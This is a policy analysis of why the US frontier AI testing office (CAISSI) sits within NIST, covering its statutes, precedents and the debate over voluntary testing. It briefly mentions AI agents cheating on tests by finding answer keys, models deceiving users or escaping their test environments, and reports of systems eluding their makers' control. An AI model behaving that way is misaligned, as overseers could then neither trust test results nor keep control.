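# Housing US frontier AI testing in NIST, a measurement agency without regulatory powers

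## NIST, the testing center and what a government tester has to do

The United States government tests the most capable AI models through a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The office dates from late 2023 and examines models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, in some cases before public release. It works by agreement with the companies, and neither it nor NIST can order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release. The office has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It had two earlier names, and "the center" here means the office under any of the three.

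### What the tests look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as more capable ones appear. These models need testing because they are general-purpose. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data instead of programming each ability, so even the developers don't have a full list of what a new model can do, and someone has to test it to find out.

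In pre-deployment testing, outsiders do some of this work before the developer releases the model. The timing matters because a release is hard to undo. A company cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but doing so disrupts its customers.

Testers mostly check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model that can discuss a dangerous subject may only be giving facts available in a library, so testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. In a simple uplift study, researchers give two groups of similar people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The task might be planning a laboratory procedure with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous organism. The method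 is still unsettled. In early December 2026 NIST was asking for public comments on a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's new term for AI.) In cyber tests, testers can measure a model's ability more directly by having it attack a closed network of practice machines and counting how many it breaks into.

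Testers also look for behavior that the developer did not intend, such as deceiving a user or escaping the closed environment in which the model runs. This worry had become much less speculative by 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, President Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming accounts of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Unintended behavior can also spoil the tests. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post on cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves. An agent that finds the answer key gets a high score whether or not it has the skill the testers meant to measure.

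These test results are harder to interpret than a reading on a scale. If a model breaks into the practice network without cheating, it has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and a more patient attacker might succeed. The tests therefore give firmer evidence of danger than of safety, and how far a clean result can be trusted depends on who did the testing and how hard they tried.

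### Regulators, security agencies and measurement agencies

Three kinds of agency could plausibly do this work, and they differ most in what happens after the test.

A regulator is an agency with the legal power to make binding rules and punish breaches. ABC News compared the center with one such agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which both tests cars and acts on the results. Its staff put crash-test dummies in cars, run the cars into walls, analyze and publish the data, and then set national safety standards. It can also order recalls and fine manufacturers.

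A security agency protects the country against foreign adversaries and does much of its work in secret. The most relevant one here is the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its staff know details of real attacks that most civilian testers aren't cleared to read. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

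NIST is the US measurement agency. It works out how to measure things so that different people get the same answer, and leaves others to use that answer.

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its website, including the page now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), lists services such as calibrating instruments, keeping official time, running an office of weights and measures, selling reference materials of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment, and maintaining the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes NIST's job in AI as working with industry and other interested parties to develop voluntary standards, guidelines and frameworks for managing risk. Nobody has to follow a NIST standard unless a regulator,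 a contract or some other law makes it binding. The center is only one part of this AI work. In its March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) presented it alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, an older and broader research unit.

### The center's names and dates

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI.
- November 2023: his administration announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it placed in NIST.
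- August 29, 2024: the institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave it access to major new models before and after release, as described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024).
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The institute stayed open.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A slide that NIST (2025) showed its advisory committee that month confirmed that the center would stay within NIST.
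- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified cyber benchmarking and a voluntary framework for looking at models before release.
- September 29, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. The center then took its third name, CAISSI.

The June 2025 change was the one with some substance, since it removed the word "safety" from the institute's title. In 2024 NIST described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI. Lutnick's version presented the center mainly as a contact point for industry. Even so, testing continued. By early June 2026 the center had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With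 Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists pre-deployment testing among the activities they cover, and reports that the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

The change of September 2026 mostly affected vocabulary. According to Wiley Rein's alert, agencies must use "super intelligence" in new communications, websites and reports, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. In the order, the new term includes everything covered by the old statutory definition of AI, not only machines smarter than people, which is the usual meaning of "superintelligence". The order also starts work on a new legal definition, which could matter later. By the next afternoon, NIST had changed its general AI page, first published in 2017. NASA also retitled Friesen's 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* NIST still lists the assessment of a Chinese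 model, GLM-5.2, under the abbreviation CAISI on the center's own web page, so anyone searching for the center's work needs all three names.

### What the center is for, officially, and who runs it

NIST currently describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The center is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and develops test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence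 agencies. It also represents the United States abroad against what NIST calls burdensome regulation of American technology.

The evaluations that the center leads in this list are unclassified, and the named risks omit nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret (though "such as" leaves room for them). The list also gives the center the job of promoting American AI as well as testing it. NIST's March 2026 slides emphasize promotion more strongly. Their five focus areas are adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favors American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Tests of new American models for dangerous abilities would have to fit under "secure deployment". Five slide headings are weak evidence of how the staff spend their time, but they suggest which work the leadership wanted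 to emphasize.

As of December 2026, Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, is the center's acting head. He took over in July (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall had served for three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the administration had hired and fired his predecessor within days in April. ABC News reported in early November that the center still had no permanent leader, and the government had not announced one by early December.

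It is less clear who gives the center its instructions than who heads it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked people at the center to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the center formally remains part of NIST.

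### The tasks of any government tester

A government tester in any agency has to obtain the model, test it competently, keep operating through changes of government, and pass its results to somebody who can act on them. The discussion below first considers which agency should host the tester, then takes these tasks in order.

A tester can easily get a model whose developer publishes the files. The center needed no one's permission to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026, or, later, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. An unreleased model sits on its developer's computers, so the tester needs either consent or a legal power to demand access. Even with access, a tester who can only type questions into the finished product will learn less than one who has weeks to work and a version without the trained-in refusals. Only the developer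 knows some facts, such as how it trained the model and what went wrong along the way, and a government may want to require companies to report these whether or not they agree to testing. A tester with poor access sees the model late or in a weaker form than the one attackers will eventually use.

A competent government tester needs a lot of computing power and staff who could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. To test what models know about weapons, it also needs classified information. For example, to judge whether a model's answer about the design of a nuclear device is right, the grader has to know the right answer already, and that knowledge is classified. An adversary might even learn from the list of questions what the government is worried about. A tester that does only unclassified work must therefore hand weapons testing to agencies with the clearances, or borrow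 their experts.

Good testing depends on the center lasting through changes of government. Staff get better at drawing out a model's abilities with practice, developers share more with people they trust, and a result is more informative when the same team ran the same test on last year's model. The center's history is not encouraging. The executive order that prompted its founding lasted only 15 months, and in 2026 the center went through two directors between April and July. A more secure office usually has both an authorization, which is a law that establishes it, and an appropriation, which is a law that funds it.

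The center then has to get its results to someone who can act on them. Sometimes telling the developer is enough, because a company that hears of a flaw in time may fix it. In 2024 NIST planned for the institute to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The results can also help federal buyers, and NIST lists an agreement under which the center supports evaluation when the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, buys AI. But if the developer disagrees with a finding, or would lose too much by waiting, only a body with legal powers can hold the model back, and the center has to persuade that body to look at the results and use its powers in time.

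## What NIST can do without powers to compel

Congress has not passed a law setting up the center, so it can draw only on NIST's powers, which come mainly from three statutes. These let NIST help companies that want help, but none lets it force a company to hand over a model or follow a standard.

### The statutes, and what each means for a company that declines

NIST's basic act, section 272 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, lists 13 functions and 32 activities. NIST may develop methods for testing equipment and systems, advise industry, make research agreements with companies, and publish data important to industry or the public that nobody else supplies. A company can turn all of this down, but NIST may still examine whatever it can buy or download and publish the results. This seems to cover evaluations like the center's of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST cannot demand an unreleased product, and the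 act sets no penalty for ignoring its advice.

Congress added an AI mandate, section 278h-1 of the same title of the U.S. Code, in January 2021, almost three years before the center existed. Under it, NIST supports technical standards for trustworthy AI and maintains a risk management framework, which Congress expressly made voluntary. Since 2022 NIST has also been allowed to set up testbeds, controlled settings for studying what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack. This permission is probably the closest the statutes come to describing the center's work. The section lets NIST obtain systems to test only through contracts and cooperation, and a developer that declines to put its model in a testbed breaks no law. The section authorized spending only for fiscal years 2021 to 2025, rising from $64 million to $93.7 million.

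The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which are mostly private organizations where companies and other interested parties agree on specifications. An agency may use other standards if it finds this unlawful or impractical, but its head must explain why to the White House budget office. NIST coordinates the system. The law doesn't bind companies, so ignoring a standard affects only those that want to sell to the government. A test method that the center wrote by itself wouldn't fall under the requirement until a consensus body adopted it.

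### How a voluntary document becomes binding

NIST's documents have more influence when somebody with more power or money uses them as a basis for their own requirements. Federal purchasing is the surest way for this to happen. A 2002 law on federal information security made NIST responsible for security standards for the government's civilian computer systems, and agencies have to follow them. A company that wants to sell encryption software to an agency must therefore meet the NIST standard, and it will often sell the same version to everyone else because maintaining two is expensive. According to NIST (2014), US industry and other countries have widely adopted these standards, although the law covers only federal systems.

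Legislatures and regulators can also refer to a NIST document in their own binding rules, which makes it legally risky to ignore the document even though its text hasn't changed. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures doing this with NIST's AI framework. Such a law might, for example, give a company a defense in court if it had followed the framework.

Private parties can do something similar. If a bank writes a NIST standard into its contract with a software supplier, the supplier breaks the contract by departing from the standard. An insurer can ask about the standard before setting a premium. In a negligence suit, where the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, either side can cite a published standard as evidence of what careful companies do, though the court need not accept it. For AI, these private uses were still mostly a prediction when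 NIST published its AI framework in January 2023. Burt, a lawyer AIwire (2023) interviewed that week, thought the framework would probably never have the force of law but expected it to "set the standard" anyway.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework went through the whole process in a little over four years. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead work on a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, from cyberattack. NIST developed it with industry and published it in February 2014. It sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and listed existing standards for each.

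That December Congress added this kind of work to the basic act. It described the standards as voluntary and "industry-led", and it prohibited NIST from requiring particular products or designs. It also barred every federal, state, tribal and local agency from using information that companies had shared for this work to regulate anyone, but left existing reporting duties unchanged. In May 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required the head of every federal agency to use the framework to manage the agency's cyber risk.

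NIST gained no new power over companies. The President imposed the requirement, and it applied to agencies that already answered to him. The AI framework has moved more slowly. In May 2026, more than three years after its publication, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require agencies to use it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That requirement would govern how agencies use AI, but it would not give the center access to unreleased models. The AI mandate also lacks the bar on regulatory use that protects companies sharing cyber information, so a developer that gives the center sensitive results has to rely on its agreement and on general trade secret law.

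### Face recognition, the closest precedent

Frameworks describe good practice. The center tests particular products, and for that the better comparison is NIST's long-running evaluation of face recognition software.

A developer that wants to take part signs an agreement and sends NIST its algorithm as a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST specifies how the program must receive images and return answers. It runs every entry on photographs that the developers don't have and counts the errors. In the one-to-many test, the program searches a large collection of faces for the person in a new photograph. It can fail by missing someone who is in the collection or by matching someone who isn't.

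NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) requires developers to let NIST publish their results with "full attribution". Companies still volunteer, in growing numbers. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, its 2018 report on one-to-many searches, covered 127 algorithms from 45 developers. Its main dataset held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. By February 2023 the count had passed 300 algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Participants include Chinese companies such as SenseTime, and new entrants were still joining in 2026.

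NIST's face recognition scores are precise enough to be useful to a buyer. In July 2024 one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found at a set rate of false matches, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Companies use good scores in their marketing, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in an August 2026 press release. Poor scores are public too. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that an Entrust algorithm ranked 178th in one category in January 2026, and that its predecessor had ranked 289th.

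NIST has begun to apply the same approach to general AI models. On July 27, 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer models and NIST tests them on data it keeps hidden, so that a model can't score well by having memorized a public test during training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that outside experts can also contribute a dataset and have NIST run leading models on it. In the first tasks, models analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST will publish the results, but its *AITE FAQ* warns that with so few tasks, a score is a poor guide to performance on anything else.

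These are tests of useful skills, and the method doesn't carry over so easily to the dangerous abilities that the center looks for:

- A face recognition developer can hand over a sealed program for NIST to run. A frontier model needs a large bank of specialized chips, and its files are among its developer's most valuable property, so the tester usually has to work through a connection to the developer's own computers.
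- Every photograph in the face tests has a known correct answer. There is no such key for how much a model would help a beginner grow a dangerous virus.
- Hidden test data are a weaker safeguard against an AI agent, which may go looking for the answers in its test environment.
- A company with a poor face recognition score can submit a new version four months later, under NIST's rules. A frontier developer is often about to release the model under test, and a late finding can upset the launch.
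- NIST can print every face recognition score without harming anyone but a vendor. A detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could itself help an attacker.

### Where NIST does have powers to compel

Congress has given NIST compulsory investigative powers in one field, building failures. The National Construction Safety Team Act, signed in October 2002, a year after the World Trade Center collapsed, lets NIST send teams to investigate failures that killed many people or could have done so. Under section 7303 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, team members may enter the property, inspect records, and test or remove pieces of the building. Section 7304 lets NIST's director issue subpoenas for witnesses and evidence. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

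NIST's own rules put persuasion first. Under *National Construction Safety Teams*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, NIST normally starts by inviting people to submit evidence voluntarily. It then makes a written request, then negotiates, and only after that issues a subpoena, which also needs the agreement of the Commerce Department's general counsel. An owner who refuses to let a team in may face a warrant. NIST can skip the early steps if evidence is about to disappear. The rules also protect some safety information that people volunteer, if disclosing it would discourage others from coming forward.

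NIST can use these powers only to find out what happened. It does not assign blame, and *15 U.S.C. § 7312* (2021) makes clear that the act gives it no authority to require building codes. This shows that Congress can let NIST compel evidence without making it a regulator. Anyone who argues that NIST could never hold such a power over AI developers has to explain why AI is different from buildings.

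NIST's powers to investigate building failures may be a poor guide to how such powers would work in AI testing. A building owner deals with NIST once, after a disaster, and NIST doesn't need the owner's goodwill again. NIST's AI center needs the same few developers to cooperate on every new model. NIST has also rarely used its building powers, so there is little record to judge by. It had completed three investigations in two decades when it last updated its explanation of the law, *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*, in January 2023.

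The other difficulty is that investigations can be slow. Champlain Towers South, an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, partly collapsed on June 24, 2021, killing 98 people. NIST's team examined two dozen possible explanations and announced its technical findings on June 22, 2026, with the final report still to come (NIST 2026). Five years may be reasonable for work on building codes that will last for decades, but an AI model under investigation would have been obsolete for most of that time. A similar law for AI accidents could still help explain why something went wrong, but it would not help with testing before release.

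### Dual_EC_DRBG and the cost of a security partner

If NIST lacks the power to compel or the expertise it needs, it can rely on an agency that has both. It did so with cryptography, and this damaged its reputation as a neutral standards body more than anything else in recent decades.

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. Most software uses a fixed procedure to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of numbers. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such procedures, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

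The procedure uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. It keeps a secret number *s*, multiplies *Q* by *s* to make an output, and multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. Working backward from the output to *s* is infeasible. But the person who chose the points might know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover the point *sQ* from an output (the output omits a few bits, which a computer can guess) and multiply it by *d*. Since *d* × *sQ* = *sP*, this gives the next secret number, which is enough to compute every later output. Ordinary users cannot tell whether anyone knows *d*.

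*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history, including the early warnings, from emails and drafts. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where *Q* came from. A colleague on the project replied that it could have been generated in a safer way, but that the NSA had vetoed the idea and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. In notes on one draft, Kelsey pleaded for somebody with more knowledge of the mathematics, including "one of the NSA guys", to check his text. In 2006 academic cryptographers showed that the output was measurably biased, but NIST standardized the procedure. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

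In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified documents that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then recommended against using the procedure and removed it from the draft standard in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST 2014). Nobody has publicly produced *d*, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents and the odd history of the points, but well-founded suspicion alone causes much of the damage to a standards body.

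NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes minutes in which NIST staff explained that the Defense Department was already using the procedure and that they had thought a back door unlikely. They conceded that they should have asked whether a standard ought to contain something that could have one. The minutes also show that federal purchasing had made things worse, because companies seeking NIST's validation for a product with this procedure had to include the original points. Over 50 validated products contained the procedure, though it wasn't necessarily switched on. The committee concluded that NIST may take the NSA's advice but must be able to judge and reject it. NIST agreed that it needed more cryptographers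 of its own.

The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, pointed out that the NSA had strengthened two earlier standards. But he objected that the agency also reads other people's communications, so outsiders can't tell which motive lies behind a given piece of advice. The same doubt could arise in AI testing. The NSA already makes the classified judgments of cyber ability under Executive Order 14409, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks has its own uses for a model that can do this well. If the center relays such judgments without the staff to check them, it will be in roughly the same position as Kelsey.

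### When voluntary measurement has worked

In the successful cases, companies benefited from taking part. Face recognition companies get a ranking they can advertise to customers, including government agencies. Frontier developers also benefit, for example from expert testing and goodwill in Washington, and several have signed agreements with the center. But a high score for dangerous ability is awkward to advertise, because it may attract cybersecurity customers but also invites restrictions. The developer with the most worrying model has the least to gain from an outside test, whereas in face recognition the company with the best product has the most to gain.

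It also helped that everyone agreed on what NIST was counting. A missed match is an error no matter who makes the software. Some cyber tests for AI are almost as clear-cut, since a model either breaks into a practice machine or doesn't. Tests of biological uplift, for which NIST has only a draft guide, are much less clear-cut. Until people accept the measure, a developer that dislikes a result can dispute the method, and it will sometimes be right.

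A president made the Cybersecurity Framework mandatory for federal agencies. A president could also order agencies to buy only models that the center has tested. This might be the easiest way to strengthen the center's position, because it requires no new law. The order would cover only government purchases, so a developer could still release an untested model to everyone else.

Trust in NIST also matters, and the Dual_EC_DRBG standard shows that this trust depends on outsiders being able to check NIST's work. Academic cryptographers found the standard's flaws because NIST had published it. The AI center can publish its methods and many of its findings on released models. It can't publish classified questions or a developer's confidential information, so the public has to trust the results of the most sensitive tests without being able to check them.

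The hardest condition for frontier AI to meet is that refusing to be tested should do little harm. If a face recognition company stays out of NIST's tests, its customers know less about its product and can buy another. NIST can leave that choice to the company because a bad product mostly harms its buyer (people whom the software wrongly identifies are a serious exception). If a frontier developer stays out and its model helps people make weapons, the victims will mostly be people who never bought it or agreed to the risk. Because only a handful of companies build such models, one refusal can leave a large part of the danger unmeasured.

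## Why the center was placed in NIST

In September 2023, two months before the Biden administration put its new testing office in NIST, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Their plan is listed as the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals. To hold a license, a company would need programs for testing models before release and for reporting harmful incidents, and the new body could audit it. The administration instead chose an agency that had no power to require access to models. Officials gave some of the reasons at the time, and outsiders offered others later.

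### The possible hosts

In theory, a new regulator fitted the job best, since Congress could have given it whatever access, staff and security clearances it needed. The idea had support outside the Senate too. According to a later account by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, its executive director told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But a new regulator needs a law, then money, then staff, and Congress still had not passed such a law by December 2026. An administration that wanted to start testing in 2024 had to use an existing agency.

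Two existing agencies had enforcement powers over companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices in most of the economy. It can demand documents and take companies to court, so it could pursue a developer that lied about its safety tests. But it had no general power to block the release of a dangerous model that the developer had described honestly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, licenses exports of sensitive technology and punishes violations. Its staff knew about chips and weapons technology but did not test language models.

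The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the NSA had better access to classified information than NIST. DHS helps protect power grids and computer networks and works on defenses against biological and chemical attack, but it had little legal authority over AI developers. The NSA knew more about cyberattacks than any other candidate. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, a company with foreign customers had good reason not to send it an unreleased product.

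Officials explained choosing NIST by praising it and said little about the agencies they passed over. The entries in the table below are therefore judgments based on what each agency could do in 2023, and others might fill in some cells differently.

| Host | Speed | Legal power over developers | Expertise in 2023 | Industry trust | Access to secrets | Political durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
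| New regulator | Slow, needs a law | Whatever Congress grants | None until it hires | Unknown | If Congress provides it | Strong once in law |
| FTC | Fast | Can investigate and sue | Consumer protection | Low | Little | Agency secure, priorities change |
| BIS | Fast | Export controls, compulsory reports | Sensitive technology | Mixed | Good | Agency secure, AI role depends on the president |
| DHS | Fast | Little | Cyber defense, infrastructure | Mixed | Good | Agency secure, AI role depends on the president |
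| NSA | Fast | Little | Cyberattack | Low for unreleased products | Best | Strong |
| NIST | Fast | None | Measurement, a small AI team | High | Limited | Friends in both parties, no law for the center |

In April 2024, after the administration had already chosen, a bipartisan group of senators drew up a shorter list. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) also called for licensing and named four possible homes for it: a new agency, the Energy Department, the Commerce Department, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. In the Commerce version, NIST and BIS would share the work. The bill the group filed that December proposed a new AI Safety Review Office in Commerce with its own under secretary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce*. So even senators who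 wanted licensing saw Commerce as a reasonable place for it, though they didn't propose giving the job to NIST alone.

The administration had split the work in a similar way. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defense, to make developers of the largest new models report on their safety tests. BIS held that power. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said on a podcast in June 2024 that NIST's institute would write guidance on testing, and that the government would base its compulsory questions to the companies on that guidance (transcript in Washington AI Network, 2024).

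The choice of NIST is easier to understand given that nobody in 2023 was proposing to rely on voluntary testing alone. Another part of the Commerce Department was going to require companies to provide information. That requirement depended on the executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, leaving the center with only voluntary testing.

### What officials said at the time

The administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, while Vice President Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), Raimondo pointed to NIST's "long history of developing standards". Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, mentioned its existing talent and its ability to bring together companies, civil society and other agencies. The institute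 would also support the tasks that Biden's order had given to Commerce two days earlier. Neither official presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. The date suggests that the administration also chose NIST because using an existing agency allowed the United States to announce an institute at the summit, though neither official gave this reason.

The argument that NIST suited the job because it lacked regulatory powers came a little later. In prepared remarks for a November 17 workshop, published by NIST (2023), a Commerce speaker described a plan to combine "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and evaluation. That July, leading companies had promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, so a tester that couldn't compel them suited a policy that was already mostly voluntary. In a January 2024 interview with AP News (*Insider Q&A*,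 2024), Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, described NIST as "a non-regulatory agency, neutral and objective". She also said her team had "more than a dozen people". NIST had decades of experience in measurement, but it still had to hire most of the people who would test frontier models.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, gave the fullest explanation in an interview on July 31, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen asked her about the institute's strategic vision, published that May, and why one office would do basic research as well as testing and guidance when the government usually gives these jobs to different agencies. In CSIS's transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Kelly answered that this combination was one of the reasons for being at NIST. She said nobody yet knew which safeguards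 worked or why models produced some of their outputs. Testers would keep running into questions that needed research, and the answers would go into the guidance. She said NIST had the scientists for this and had already worked this way on its AI risk framework.

Kelly also said the institute was not a regulator because frontier models were changing so quickly that it had to be "nimble". This argument is strong for guidance. A regulator normally has to propose a rule, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court, whereas NIST can revise a voluntary document whenever its staff learn something. The argument is weaker for testing, because a legal right to see a model wouldn't stop the testers from changing their tests every week.

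Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came close to contradicting herself in November 2024, when the institute hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco. She said that if governments can't certify that a system is safe, "it shouldn't be released" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*). A few minutes later she told the audience that the institute was not a regulator. It had no power to stop anyone from releasing an uncertified model, so her principle depended on companies' willingness to wait.

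### Reasons from outside the government

Anthropic, a developer that NIST would later test, made one argument for the agency before the decision. Its *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (April 2023) called more money for NIST a "shovel ready" alternative to creating new agencies and recommended an increase of $15 million. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described this in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* as something that "doesn't require anything too wild." A developer has an interest in being tested by an agency that can't punish it. But Anthropic presented measurement as a first step toward regulation, because a regulator can't enforce a safety threshold that nobody knows how to measure.

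Other outsiders made their case after the institute opened. In July 2024, 50 groups asked the Senate to establish it in law. One of them, the Federation of American Scientists (2024), saw NIST's lack of regulatory authority and its long work with companies as advantages. In March 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) cited NIST's face recognition tests as a precedent and argued that only a government agency could bring everyone together.

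The claim that NIST would last through changes of government also appears mainly in these later defenses. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), published a month before Trump returned to office, the policy analyst Dean Ball said that NIST had fans in both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, praised the efficiency of having one agency provide technical services to the whole government. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan made a similar appeal to the incoming administration, saying that the institute was "totally non-regulatory" and that he didn't see why that wouldn't be bipartisan. By then, defenders were using the argument to try to save the institute from an administration that had promised to repeal the order behind it.

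*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory powers. Three governments with different legal systems made the same basic choice, which suggests that NIST's history was not the only reason for it. A technical office without regulatory powers is also the quickest kind to set up.

### Do companies tell more to a tester that can't punish them?

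One argument for placing the center in NIST is that the agency can learn more from developers because it doesn't regulate them. Suppose a developer discovers that its next model is good at breaking into computers. If the government's testers can delay the launch or fine the company, its lawyers will want to check every answer before it goes out, and they may send only what the law requires. If the testers can only give advice, the engineers can show them unfinished results and ask for help.

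Officials described such relationships. Locascio told Bloomberg Government that NIST had "a pretty seamless relationship" with companies. Buchanan told CSIS that employees at AI companies had admitted to knowing little about the risks where AI meets biology, and were grateful for government experts who understood them. This is decent evidence that companies wanted the help, but it doesn't show that they were candid. Checking that would require comparing what a company told the center with what the company knew.

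Critics object that even a candid company decides which model to show the center, when, and for how long. In Just Security, an online law and policy journal, critics of the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 wrote that a safety regime exists to "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The same objection applies to the center. It may learn a lot from careful companies but nothing from a reckless one, and its reports would then make the industry look safer than it is.

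Defenders can reply that a legal right to a model is less useful than it sounds. Testers need the developer's engineers to get an unreleased system running and explain its odd behavior, and engineers compelled by law to answer will probably volunteer less. Defenders can also say that in 2023 the realistic alternative to voluntary access was no access.

Both sides tend to treat the power to compel and the power to punish as the same thing, although NIST's investigators of building failures have only the power to compel. The candor argument is a good reason not to let the testers impose penalties, but a much weaker reason to let a company refuse to show them the model.

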